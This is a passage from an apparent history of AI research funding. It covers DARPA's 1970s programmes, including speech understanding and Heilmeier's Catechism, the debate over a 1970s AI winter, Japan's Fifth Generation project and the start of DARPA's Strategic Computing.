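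ARPA reviewed 403 projects and disqualified none. It asked only that each project have at least one military application, and it did not draw up a list of military functions to check projects against. The auditors doubted several of its choices, including a nearly $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioural scientists, which they thought might suit the National Science Foundation better. Officials in the armed services told the auditors that the right phrases could make nearly any project look relevant.

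ARPA's director, however, told Congress that he and his deputy had already reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and pushed the agency toward military work. He said the main effect of section 203 was that ARPA now had to write down each project's military purpose.

The amendment therefore cannot have cut off AI research directly, though popular accounts often suggest it did. It may still have mattered a good deal. The National Research Council argues that IPTO's directors now had to justify AI research by its immediate usefulness to the armed forces, and some members of Congress were asking why the military was paying for programs that played chess and checkers. A sentence about military relevance was easy to write in 1970, but a stricter director could later ask the laboratory to live up to it.

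### Heilmeier's questions

IPTO had begun to manage AI research more tightly before Heilmeier arrived. Lawrence Roberts, who became its head in 1969, created a formal AI programme with its own budget line. Until then, much of the money had been included in larger projects such as MAC. The Pentagon, the White House and Congress could examine a separate line more easily, and researchers had to write more interim reports to justify the spending.

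According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Licklider found on his return to IPTO that relevance and product development now came before basic research, and he failed to get approval for a new programme on the science of managing information. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected to setting milestones for basic research because "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

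The Lighthill report gave American officials another reason to scrutinise AI. The Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's programme, and it raised some of the same questions, even though some leading AI researchers sat on it. Heilmeier, then a senior research official at the Pentagon, used the panel's findings. DARPA moved money from robotics to work with a definite military purpose, which hurt SRI, the home of the robot Shakey. SRI's work on planning and machine vision proved lasting, but it was not what DARPA had come to expect. How much the Lighthill report contributed to these changes is uncertain, since the AI researcher Saul Amarel maintained that it "didn't affect this country".

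Heilmeier had invented a liquid crystal display at the electronics company RCA, and he ran DARPA from late 1974 to the end of 1977. In an interview for DARPA (2007), he recalled that some of his predecessors had stopped reading the orders that released money to projects. He read every one, and he and his staff agreed on a standard set of questions, which they called the Catechism:

- What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
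- How do people do it today, and what limits them?
- What is new in your approach, and why do you think it can succeed?
- If you succeed, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

AI researchers disliked this at first. Heilmeier thought that some of their work was very good and that some would take a very long time, but he could not see any of it contributing to national security. He complained that they sent him no useful reports or interesting proposals and still expected to be paid. They told him that their job was to do basic research and his was to get them the money.

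Heilmeier eventually agreed with the laboratories that DARPA would keep paying for basic research if they also took on some military problems they could solve soon. One was to identify Morse code operators by their individual ways of tapping the key. Another was to automate the work of Navy specialists who could pick out a submarine from the wavy lines that underwater microphones traced on paper. Heilmeier remembered both efforts as "reasonably successful", and they allowed him to tell Congress that AI was doing something useful.

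He needed arguments like that because Congress wanted to reduce defence spending and tended to take money from research to pay for weapons. AI was also competing with projects he cared about more, above all a stealth aircraft and a way to find quiet submarines at long range. He later wondered whether he should have spent more time on computer science.

The man who made the decisions gave this account thirty years later, and it is probably kinder to him than the laboratories' accounts would have been. The abstract of the Charles Babbage Institute's *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) describes the same period as one of "attempts to cut back" AI research, especially on speech recognition. Both accounts can be true, because a director may try to cut a programme, meet resistance and settle for changing it.

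### The speech programme

The most popular story about broken promises in this period is about speech recognition. In the usual version, Carnegie Mellon led DARPA to expect a machine that would obey a pilot's spoken commands, but the system it delivered understood only sentences with the words in a particular order. DARPA felt duped and in 1974 cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year.

The National Research Council gives a different account, in which the most extravagant demand came from the funder. Roberts started the Speech Understanding Research programme in 1971, against the advice of a committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also led the ALPAC inquiry into machine translation. Pierce had already attacked speech recognition in a published letter in 1969, and by Roberts's account he said it would be impossible to make a computer understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could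 handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and Newell, a leading AI researcher, persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people.

Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow it with another five-year project. The money covered the whole programme, which had major groups at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, System Development Corporation and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

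Its best system was Harpy, whose designers combined grammar rules and word pronunciations into one large network. Each path through the network was a sentence that the program could accept. As Harpy processed a recording, it followed the paths that best matched the sounds and dropped the others. This was a practical way to limit the combinatorial explosion, but Harpy could understand only sentences that its designers had allowed for.

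The speech scientist Dennis Klatt compared the systems in a 1977 review. The programme's target was a system that misunderstood fewer than 10% of sentences. Harpy, which had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and was tested with five speakers, beat the target on paper, misunderstanding about 5%.

The programme began before anyone had settled the details of the tests. The vocabulary target did little to specify how hard the sentences had to be. Harpy's grammar allowed an average of about 33 possible words at each point in a sentence, while BBN's allowed nearly 200, so BBN's system was attempting a much harder task. It understood fewer than half of its test sentences. A sceptic could therefore argue that Harpy had succeeded by making the problem easier, and a supporter could reply that the agreed target had never ruled this out. The joint system from SRI and System Development Corporation never reached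 testing.

Some researchers, and some of DARPA's own research managers, concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA did not fund the second five years. That part of the popular story is accurate. But DARPA declined to renew the programme after its planned five years rather than cancelling a contract halfway through, and the $3 million was the annual budget for all the groups together. People at DARPA were disappointed, but the evidence for deception is weak.

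Licklider thought the programme had met its main objectives but that this "wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced an obviously good device that people could see working. He also thought speech understanding was a little ahead of its time. His account seems a better explanation than fraud. A programme can meet its research targets without producing a convincing demonstration, and a director who asked what difference a project would make to national security was likely to care more about the demonstration. Heilmeier's question about the final exam was still fair, because if Roberts and the laboratories had agreed on the tests in 1971, they would at least have known in 1976 whether the work had passed.

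DARPA applied this lesson when it returned to large-scale speech research in 1984. Its managers and the researchers agreed in advance on how to evaluate the work. Regular tests on common material helped good techniques spread quickly, though critics thought the tests also narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

Knowledge from the 1970s programme survived the funding gap. James and Janet Baker had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon during the programme, using statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Their program, Dragon, was a forerunner of Harpy. They moved to IBM in 1975, where a later version could handle 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode a sentence. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, and in 1997 the company released a dictation program for personal computers with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. The programme that some DARPA managers had written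 off thus led to a leading commercial product, but it took more than twenty years after the programme ended, and no funder in 1976 could have counted on it.

### How promises grow

Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, gave the best-known account of how researchers came to overpromise. He told the historian Daniel Crevier that many of them had been caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration".

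The cycle starts when a laboratory wins a grant by promising more than it can do. It makes some progress but falls well short. When it applies again, a more realistic promise would look like a retreat and might lead the funder to ask why it should keep paying, so the laboratory promises even more than it did the first time. Even if its work improves, the gap between promise and results may be wider at the next renewal because the promise has grown too. This can happen without anyone lying, as long as each researcher believes that the next few years will go better than the last few and notices that cautious proposals do badly.

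The account plausibly explains why a field might go on exaggerating after its first predictions had failed, but it fits ARPA's early practice rather poorly. Haigh describes large contracts that ARPA awarded on a handshake, and Heilmeier complained that AI researchers expected money without writing proposals. Written promises could not have trapped researchers who hardly wrote proposals, though those researchers could have made the same kind of promises in conversation, which would have left no record.

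Moravec's mechanism probably became stronger after 1969, when Roberts's separate budget and the Mansfield Amendment forced laboratories to put more of their case in writing. For a few years DARPA asked researchers to say what their work was for but had no reliable way to check the answers, which rewarded bold claims and did little to punish them. The escalation was not inevitable, since the speech programme's advisers cut its vocabulary target by nine-tenths before the work started.

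Moravec also recalled that people at DARPA had talked of teaching some researchers a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing. He may well have reported the mood accurately, but his account is weaker evidence of what DARPA did, because the National Research Council found that AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much".

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

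Figures for DARPA's spending on AI in the 1970s are hard to find. The National Research Council's yearly tables of federal spending on AI begin only in 1984, and the Council based its judgement about the 1970s largely on published histories and interviews rather than the funders' own records. The defence authorisation acts give only a rough idea of the background. The U.S. Congress authorised $450.2 million for research by the defence agencies, including ARPA, for fiscal year 1970 and $505.6 million for 1974. That is a rise of 12%, but prices rose by nearly a quarter, so the agencies' research money fell by about a tenth in real terms. These totals also cover lasers, nuclear effects and much else, so they cannot show whether AI did better or worse than the rest.

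In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh instead measures the size of the AI community. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists, had a special interest group for AI called SIGART. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report came out in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also attracting a larger share of computer scientists, and by 1978 one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART.

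Haigh also found that use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a large collection of English-language books stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period histories usually describe as a golden age, and then grew steadily from 1970 to 1980. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, and two years later American researchers founded their own national association.

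He does not deny that DARPA's favourite laboratories had a hard time. He argues that their experience is now treated as the history of the whole field because their researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Most people in AI worked elsewhere and had never had a large ARPA contract.

Membership is good enough evidence of interest to rule out the idea that people abandoned AI in the 1970s, but it is poor evidence of funding. Joining a society costs very little, while a laboratory with a robot and a large computer needs millions of dollars. Many SIGART members were students, or worked in other fields and thought AI might be useful to them. The book counts have a similar weakness, since a book attacking AI uses the phrase as often as one praising it, and several well-known attacks appeared in the 1970s.

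A funding shortage can grow even while membership rises. If funding had stayed level from 1973 to 1978, the money per SIGART member would have fallen by almost two-thirds. Not every member was looking for a grant, but a young researcher could easily have found money much scarcer in 1978 even if no agency had cut its budget. This may partly explain why people's memories of the decade differ so much from Haigh's figures.

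On the available evidence, Haigh is right that the United States had no AI winter in the 1970s. Interest rose strongly, and the best-informed account of the funding shows no large fall at the three main universities. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, use the milder heading "AI Autumn", which suits the American case better.

American researchers suffered real losses, but only in some labs and fields. SRI's robotics group lost support for work that later proved valuable. Speech researchers lost their main government programme for about eight years, although industry kept some of them employed. MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon kept their funding but had to spend more time on work for the Navy's submarines and the Army's radio operators, or at least on explaining how their research might eventually help the Navy and Army.

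## Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 to 1995

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build computers that would reason by logic and share the work among about a thousand processors. MITI paid for all ten years, added an eleventh, and then ran a two-year follow-on to spread the results. The engineers reached the lower end of their speed target, but almost no one outside the project used their machines. Many people abroad had expected a computer that could think and talk, and by that standard the project failed. MITI's planners had encouraged such hopes, and Western scientists who wanted money from their own governments helped spread them.

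### The plan

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with foreign ones, and MITI wanted a project that would produce original science. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro wrote in 1982 that the project would "refute accusations that Japan is only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad". He quoted the passage when he returned to evaluate the results (Shapiro 1992).

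In 1979 JIPDEC, a computing development centre working for MITI, set up a committee under Tohru Moto-oka to decide what sort of computer would be most useful in the 1990s. The members called this computer the fifth generation. Engineers counted four earlier generations, made from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very dense chips, so the name implied that Japan would take the next step before anyone else. After well over a hundred meetings, the committee chose a machine based on logic programming.

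In logic programming, the programmer gives the computer facts and rules instead of a list of instructions. For example:

- Aiko is a parent of Ben.
- Ben is a parent of Chie.
- X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y, and Y is a parent of Z.

Someone then asks who Chie's grandparent is. The program matches the question to the rule, which turns it into two smaller questions: who is Chie's parent, and who is that person's parent? It searches the facts, finds Ben and then Aiko, and gives Aiko as the answer. This takes three steps, one for the rule and one for each fact. Each step is a logical inference, and engineers measured the speed of such machines in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

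When MITI announced the project, Prolog, the main logic programming language, ran at 40,000 LIPS at best, according to David Warren in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*. Warren had helped write the fast Edinburgh version of Prolog. At 40,000 LIPS, a computer could answer about 13,000 questions like the one about Chie every second. The committee wanted between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS, 2,500 to 25,000 times faster.

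The project planned to reach its goal by using a thousand processors at once. A hard question usually has many possible lines of reasoning, and separate processors can follow them at the same time. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, saw logic as the link between parallel hardware and programs that drew on large stores of knowledge. The knowledge mattered because, as Lighthill had pointed out, speed alone does little against the combinatorial explosion.

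MITI and the computer companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to do the work. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy research director at ICOT, that gives the budget for each stage.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Aim | Budget (yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | about 8 billion |
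| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium subsystems | about 22 billion |
| Final | 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | about 21 billion |
| Extension | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 billion |

MITI covered all of the project's costs, but it had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million at 130 yen to the dollar.

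ICOT opened with about 40 researchers and had about 200 by 1992, including some foreign visitors (Michard, 1992). Computer companies lent ICOT most of its researchers for three years at a time. *The Fifth Generation Computer Project, 1982–1991* (Fransman, 2009) describes the companies' initial opposition. Warren understood that ICOT could not choose most of its own staff, and thought this put it at a disadvantage compared with similar institutes in Europe and America.

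### The Japanese threat

MITI presented the plan at an international conference in October 1981. The plan's measurable commitments concerned speed and the number of processors, but MITI also expressed much broader hopes. Gaines recalls that the announcement heavily emphasized artificial intelligence and new ways for people to communicate with computers. Warren found the original plan "rather broad and fuzzy", with some apparently grandiose objectives.

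Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist who gave an invited lecture at the conference, writes in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the first report on the project contained a vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and that the public mistook this vision for the final targets. This only partly excuses the planners, who put a grand vision into an official document to win support and should have expected readers to believe it.

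Journalists made the project sound even bigger. Its budget was less than half a billion dollars, but the Los Angeles Times' *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), a report on its first American demonstration, described a "multibillion-dollar effort", comparable to the moon landings, to build a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands.

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford did more than any other American scientist to turn the project into an argument for spending at home. He had many contacts in Japan and led one of the main expert systems groups, which had built DENDRAL, the chemistry program that Lighthill had praised. In 1983 he and Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World*. They argued that knowledge engineering, the craft of building expert systems, would dominate computing by the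 1990s. They expected ICOT to largely meet its goals, and concluded that the United States would fall behind in computing unless it organised a similar effort.

John McCarthy had visited ICOT and was much less alarmed. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), written for *Reason*, he pointed out that the project had only about forty engineers and scientists, all under 35, and was a tiny part of Japan's computer research. He had little doubt that they could build parallel machines for logic programming, which he considered straightforward engineering. But "knowledge information processing", the official name for what the machines would do, seemed to him to promise great advances toward AI while being "non-committal about specific performance". Some of the goals, such as giving computers common sense, needed scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who at ICOT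 was working on common sense, his own research subject, and was told "no-one".

The point about discoveries weakens Feigenbaum and McCorduck's case considerably. If nobody could schedule the discoveries, Japan was unlikely to have them by 1992, and the United States had less reason to hurry. McCarthy agreed that knowledge engineering would become more important, and he thought Feigenbaum and McCorduck were properly cautious about what kind of American project to set up. He criticized Western computer scientists in general more harshly, saying they had used the Japanese announcement as an occasion for "spurring their colleagues and their governments". He complained of "apocalyptic language" that made it sound as if only one country's computer industry could survive.

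A leading American researcher was saying as early as 1983 that his colleagues had exaggerated the threat. The fear could still have been sincere, since Japan had already taken the lead in making cars. *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (Stevens, 1992) gives two reasons why Americans and Europeans were afraid. The project challenged their belief that they led the world in basic research, and if it had produced commercial products, they would have had little to compete with in the short term. Rick Stevens worked at Argonne National Laboratory and had collaborated with ICOT for several years.

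The Western response was large and included Britain's Alvey Programme, DARPA's Strategic Computing and the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a joint research company in Texas backed by more than 20 American firms. A 1987 guest editorial in the ICL Technical Journal, published by a British computer maker, described MCC as "far larger" than ICOT, the institute whose announcement had helped prompt MCC's creation.

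The exaggeration had helped Western researchers raise money, but it later hurt ICOT. Bibel wrote in 1992 that some people had overreacted at the start and talked of a technological war. When their fears did not come true, he said, some overreacted again and called the project a failure. Warren thought the announcement had raised expectations that the project could never have met, which made it hard for most of the world to see the project as a success. Some of those expectations came from Tokyo, but ICOT's engineers were also judged by claims that other people had made about them.

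### What ICOT built

ICOT's first machine was a single-user workstation called PSI. Its processor ran an extended version of Prolog, and ICOT wrote the whole operating system in the same language. The engineers then linked PSI processors together and later designed parallel machines from scratch.

Prolog suited those machines poorly because it had no built-in way to run many activities at once. Kazunori Ueda, one of ICOT's researchers, designed a simpler language that became the basis of KL1, which all the later machines used. Unlike Prolog, KL1 can't go back and try a different choice. Suppose Chie has a second parent, Dai, whose own parent is Emi. A Prolog program that has found Aiko can go back, try Dai instead, and find Emi, while a KL1 program commits to the first choice that fits. Committing to one choice makes it much easier to coordinate hundreds of processors, but programmers who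 want every answer have to write the search themselves.

Warren thought this was a serious mistake. Logic programming was attractive partly because the computer could work out by itself which parts of a problem to tackle at the same time, whereas KL1 left programmers to design the parallelism. He considered the language too low-level for most users and too high-level to be an efficient foundation for everything else. Bibel defended it as the best compromise anyone could have found at the time. Warren had a rival system at Bristol, so he wasn't neutral, but his complaint concerned a central part of the original plan. ICOT had chosen logic because it would make difficult programs easier to write, and then gave up part of that advantage to make them run in parallel.

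By 1992 ICOT had five designs for its Parallel Inference Machine. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM* lists them with 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors. The plan had called for one prototype with a thousand. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* cites "about 1,000 processors in total", which is true only of the five machines combined.

The speed figures also need care. On a small test program, one processor in the larger machines managed 300,000 to 600,000 steps a second, according to *What is PIM?*, and from this ICOT calculated about 250 million for the full 512-processor machine. This calculation assumes that the processors rarely wait for one another. Warren accepted that ICOT had passed 100 million LIPS and called the achievement remarkable, since large parallel machines hardly existed when the project began. But he added that an inference in KL1 was not quite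 as powerful as one in Prolog. The *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* contains the same warning, that these "may not quite be the original LIPS". ICOT therefore met the lower target, using a slightly easier unit of measurement, but did not reach a billion.

ICOT's staff wrote PIMOS, an operating system of about 133,000 lines, almost entirely in KL1. They also wrote database systems and programs for legal reasoning, chip design and genetics. The most striking result came from MGTP, a program that proved mathematical theorems. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, says that it solved previously open problems, which very few programs had done. One solution took three hours on a machine with 256 processors, and Stickel estimated that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. Since 256 times three hours is 32 days, the program must have used the processors very efficiently.

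None of this work produced a computer that people could talk to. At Argonne in October 1989, ICOT demonstrated a 16-processor machine about the size of two refrigerators. ICOT's leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected. Fuchi told reporters that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming for it, not understanding language. One American analyst complained that the Japanese had promised 1,000 processors and reached only 64, though the larger machines were still to come. The retreat from AI was more lasting, and as late as 1996 the journal of Japan's main computing society printed an article titled *Did ICOT Conduct Research on AI?*

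### Why the special hardware lost

The decision to design special processors looked sensible in 1982. In *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, Seif Haridi and Siwert Sundström of the Swedish Institute of Computer Science recalled a clear worldwide trend at the time toward dedicated machines for AI. Logic programs spend much of their time checking what kind of data they have and following chains of references from one item to another. ICOT's processors labeled every piece of data and had a special instruction for following the chains, so they could do this work in fewer steps.

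A specialized processor takes years to design, and ordinary ones improve in the meantime. Suppose a specialized design is five times as fast as the best ordinary chip when work begins, and takes four years to finish. If ordinary chips double in speed every 18 months, they will be about six times faster by then, and the specialized processor will be slower than the best of them.

In his report on ICOT, Stickel gave an economic reason to expect this. A company that sells a general-purpose processor to a mass market can spend the revenue on improving it, and in time the processor may compete with specialised ones even on tasks for which it is badly suited. ICOT had no such market. Stickel blamed the machines' lack of commercial appeal on the choice of special processors, though he also thought nothing better was available for ICOT's own research.

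In 1992, Warren wrote that fast ordinary processors already equalled or beat the PSI machines at running logic programs. He thought that parallel computers already on sale might come close to ICOT's newest machines if someone moved the software onto them. Stevens asked whether special hardware made knowledge-based programs faster, and answered "NO". Cheaper workstations were also displacing Lisp machines, the special computers on which American companies had been running AI programs.

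Bibel disagreed. He conceded that general-purpose machines might be ahead for now, but was convinced that computers designed for logic would eventually become crucial. He gave no measurements to support this, and Warren's comparison with machines people could buy is better evidence.

The special hardware also kept other researchers away from the software. Most of the software ran only on ICOT's machines, and Haridi and Sundström said that other institutions never made much effective use of the computers ICOT sent them. ICOT had a version of KL1 for ordinary workstations, but it was too slow for the large programs. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily test ICOT's claims, find faults or build on the results. In 1992 MITI decided to give the software away, which the Swedish reviewers thought it should have done earlier.

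Warren blamed ICOT's difficulty in changing course on a rigid plan that fixed the project's length, milestones and hardware years in advance. Haridi and Sundström complained that ICOT had spent most of its last four years building prototypes of technology it had already worked out. ICOT said it planned each stage only at the end of the previous one, so that it could use what it had learned. It did replace Prolog with KL1, so the plan was not completely rigid. But MITI had committed itself to a prototype with a stated speed, and switching to bought-in processors halfway through would have meant giving up the most visible thing the project was supposed to produce.

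### The friendly reviewers

On 3 June 1992, during the project's final conference, ICOT held a closed meeting in a Tokyo hotel to hear what foreign scientists thought of the results. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) describes the expected attendees as researchers "who have cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Ten of them spoke for ten minutes each, and MITI officials attended.

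Shapiro, one of the speakers, wrote that the meeting seemed like "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against two MITI officials. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open. As far as he knew, nobody had coordinated the speeches, so he allowed that "perhaps the opinions expressed were sensible after all". But people who have spent their careers on the same idea can agree without coordinating. Shapiro himself suggested that ICOT pay for research groups around the world, with perhaps fifty grants of 10 million yen a year. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased, and asked "what is wrong with sharing similar visions in science?"

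The reviewers' criticisms are therefore stronger evidence than their praise. Shapiro said that he and other believers had hoped that by 1992 they would see commercial applications well on their way and proof "beyond doubt" that logic programming was the better approach. Neither had happened. He wrote that ICOT's applications showed the approach's practicality, but "not its conclusive superiority". He thought this was partly because ICOT's staff had written them in an artificial setting, when the people who needed such programs should have written them.

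Bibel described four ways to judge the project. An accountant would check off the original targets, a journalist would compare the results with public expectations, an economist would look for economic effects, and a scientist would ask how the world differed because of the project. He judged it as a scientist and called it "an outstanding success", but admitted that an economist would have to call it a total failure for the time being, because its economic impact was "probably close to zero".

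Whether the economist's verdict is fair depends on what MITI was trying to do. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that making Japanese industry more competitive "was never the goal", and that MITI mainly wanted to fund basic research for the benefit of the international community. Furukawa's account partly supports them, describing a deliberate shift from catching up with foreign companies to contributing to world science. But both accounts were written after the commercial results had disappointed. Shapiro's 1982 account is better evidence of the original aims. He listed two, which were to raise Japan's standing through original research and to develop systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". ICOT achieved the first aim. It also built the systems, but the world's major applications ran on other machines.

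Stevens thought the confusion was more fundamental, and that many people could not tell whether they were judging basic research or product development. A negative result can be useful in basic research, but a product that nobody wants has failed. He advised funders and researchers to decide before they began which kind of project they were running and how they would evaluate it. DARPA's speech programme had much the same problem in 1976.

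### An ending on schedule

The Fifth Generation project did not collapse. MITI extended the final stage by a year to evaluate and improve the prototype, though on about half the average annual budget of the previous three years. It then ran the two-year follow-on until March 1995, and ICOT closed. Bibel had wanted the institute to continue for about five more years, so the reviewers got only part of what they asked for. MITI had been planning a successor since at least 1990, which suggests it was moving to the next programme on its usual timetable, whatever it privately thought of the results.

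Japanese companies showed little enthusiasm for taking the work further. The *Report on FGCS Project*, another of the 1992 evaluations, finds this odd, because the manufacturers had supplied many of the staff and built hardware under contract. It tentatively suggests that ICOT may not have tried hard enough to win their real support.

In the follow-on project, ICOT's programmers dealt with the hardware problem by producing KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary Unix workstations. By December 1994, Kumon and Hatazawa (1994) were comparing its speed with that of the special machines. Anyone with a workstation could then try the language, but the project had only a few months left. A successor organisation, the Research Institute for Advanced Information Technology (AITEC), took over the publicity. AITEC was still promoting the technology in *News on FGCS Technology and related activities* (1997),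 two years after ICOT closed.

Evan Tick, who had worked at ICOT for a year, argues in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that the project's less noticed success was to train a generation of computer scientists. He wrote that ICOT had produced an unusually large number of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and professors for most of the country's major universities. Engineers from rival companies had worked side by side, and several later moved to other companies or to universities, which was unusual in Japan, where people expected to stay with one employer for life. Tick described these views as unsubstantiated opinions, but other reviewers also noticed how much better connected Japanese researchers had become.

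Logic programming as a field had more to lose. ICOT had given it a tremendous boost, in Warren's words, and according to Stevens had largely decided its direction. Many specialists never fully accepted the resulting KL1 style of programming, and Ueda later noted in *Concurrent Logic/Constraint Programming* that many people thought it had rather little to do with the rest of logic programming. Stevens correctly predicted in 1992 that the world would probably not adopt systems of this kind as a major alternative to conventional ones. The ideas did not vanish, however, and Ueda was still drawing "hard-won lessons" from the project in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018).

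MITI continued to fund advanced computing, contrary to the worst case Drew McDermott had imagined in 1984. Its next programme, Real World Computing, was another ten-year effort with similar funding and included work on neural networks. Hwang (황, 1992) reports in *제 5세대 컴퓨터 硏究의 功過*, a South Korean assessment of the Fifth Generation project's merits and faults, that the new programme's founding committee met on 19 and 20 May 1992. The foreign reviewers gathered in Tokyo to plead for ICOT two weeks later.

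## DARPA's Strategic Computing programme and its cuts, 1983 to 1993

Strategic Computing was DARPA's attempt to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason about military problems. Between 1983 and 1993 the agency spent about $1 billion on it, on top of its usual computing budget. In 1984 Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the programme collapsed because its autonomous vehicles failed to move. The main vehicle passed its tests, but DARPA stopped developing it anyway. A new head of computing research then cut spending on AI by about a third, and the programme's main aim became building fast parallel computers.

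The fullest account is Roland and Shiman's history. DARPA commissioned it but withdrew its money before they had finished, and they never got complete access to the agency's files. Many of their best documents came from the attics, basements and garages of former employees.

### Kahn's research and Cooper's applications

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office from 1979, thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million on them over six years. He expected military uses to follow, but he would not say exactly what they would be or when they would arrive, because he thought that was like asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find.

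Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981 to 1985, also wanted to pay for the research, but he doubted he could win support for it in that form. He had run a NASA space centre and expected a large programme to have a goal, dates and milestones. Members of Congress and their aides liked the idea when he tried it out on them, but advised him to bring a much clearer proposal. In September 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a computer scientist known for her work on chip design, rewrite the plan. Kahn found her version "punchy" and "inflammatory". He agreed to supply the timetables Cooper still wanted, on condition that the document named no authors.

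The plan of October 1983 offered one application to each of the armed services:

- **For the army, an autonomous land vehicle.** It might travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, scout a target and report back.
- **For the air force, a pilot's associate.** This cockpit assistant would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats and help to plan the mission.
- **For the navy, a battle management system.** It would estimate what enemy forces were doing, suggest ways to attack them and draft the orders.

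Cooper also invoked competition from Japan, which Roland and Shiman think did more than the applications to win over Congress. Kahn and Cooper had visited Japan and concluded that the Fifth Generation project was far behind American research and heading in the wrong direction. But Edward Feigenbaum's warnings had alarmed Congress, and Cooper used that alarm. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later admitted. He was raising money on a threat he did not believe in, although this was not overpromising, since it concerned a rival's prospects and not DARPA's own. The tactic worked very well, and in April 1983 a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee told Cooper that the $50 million he wanted for the first year was too little.

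Early on, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group formed out of concern about nuclear war, attacked the applications as "killer robots", which only improved the programme's standing in the Pentagon. Two members of a Defense Department advisory panel, Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, doubted that AI was as ready as the plan assumed. Brooks had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, and Everett was a veteran of air defence computing. Brooks feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not yet ripe. The panel did not report until December 1984, when the programme had been running for a year.

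### A pyramid on a timetable

Kahn pictured the programme as a pyramid. Better chips at the bottom would make parallel computers possible. Those computers would be fast enough to run new software for vision, speech, ordinary written language and expert systems, and that software would make the applications work. Cooper and Conway kept the pyramid but started from the applications, so the needs of the army, navy and air force would determine what the researchers worked on. Charts at the back of the plan gave dates for each part up to 1993.

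The land vehicle needed large advances in each layer. DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision software would require 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the computers of 1983 could manage. The machines running it also had to be small enough to fit on board. To plan its route, the vehicle would need an expert system that could apply 7,000 rules a second, while existing systems applied 50 to 100.

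The plan's biggest weakness was that DARPA started every layer at about the same time. The teams building the applications had to choose computers and write software years before the research they were counting on could be finished. DARPA had acknowledged in an earlier draft that success would depend on "technological breakthroughs", which nobody could schedule. Contracting delays made the problem worse. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the land vehicle contract in August 1984, but the groups doing vision research for the vehicle signed theirs from January 1985 until well into 1986.

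Even when the research went well, the results were hard to combine. About a dozen groups worked on computer vision, each with its own machines, programming languages and habits. Ronald Ohlander, who managed AI research at DARPA, wanted one contractor in each field to assemble everyone's results into a complete system for use in the programme's applications. He left in 1985, and his successors never fully carried out this plan. Carnegie Mellon, which had this job for vision, found that software written elsewhere was difficult to fit into its own vehicle and usually worked badly outside the laboratory, so it eventually wrote what it needed itself.

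DARPA paid two start-ups, IntelliCorp and Teknowledge, to develop a general-purpose expert system that any application team could fill with its own specialist knowledge. The companies built useful parts, but neither delivered the powerful general tool DARPA wanted, so the application teams had to rely more and more on software written for a single task.

### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

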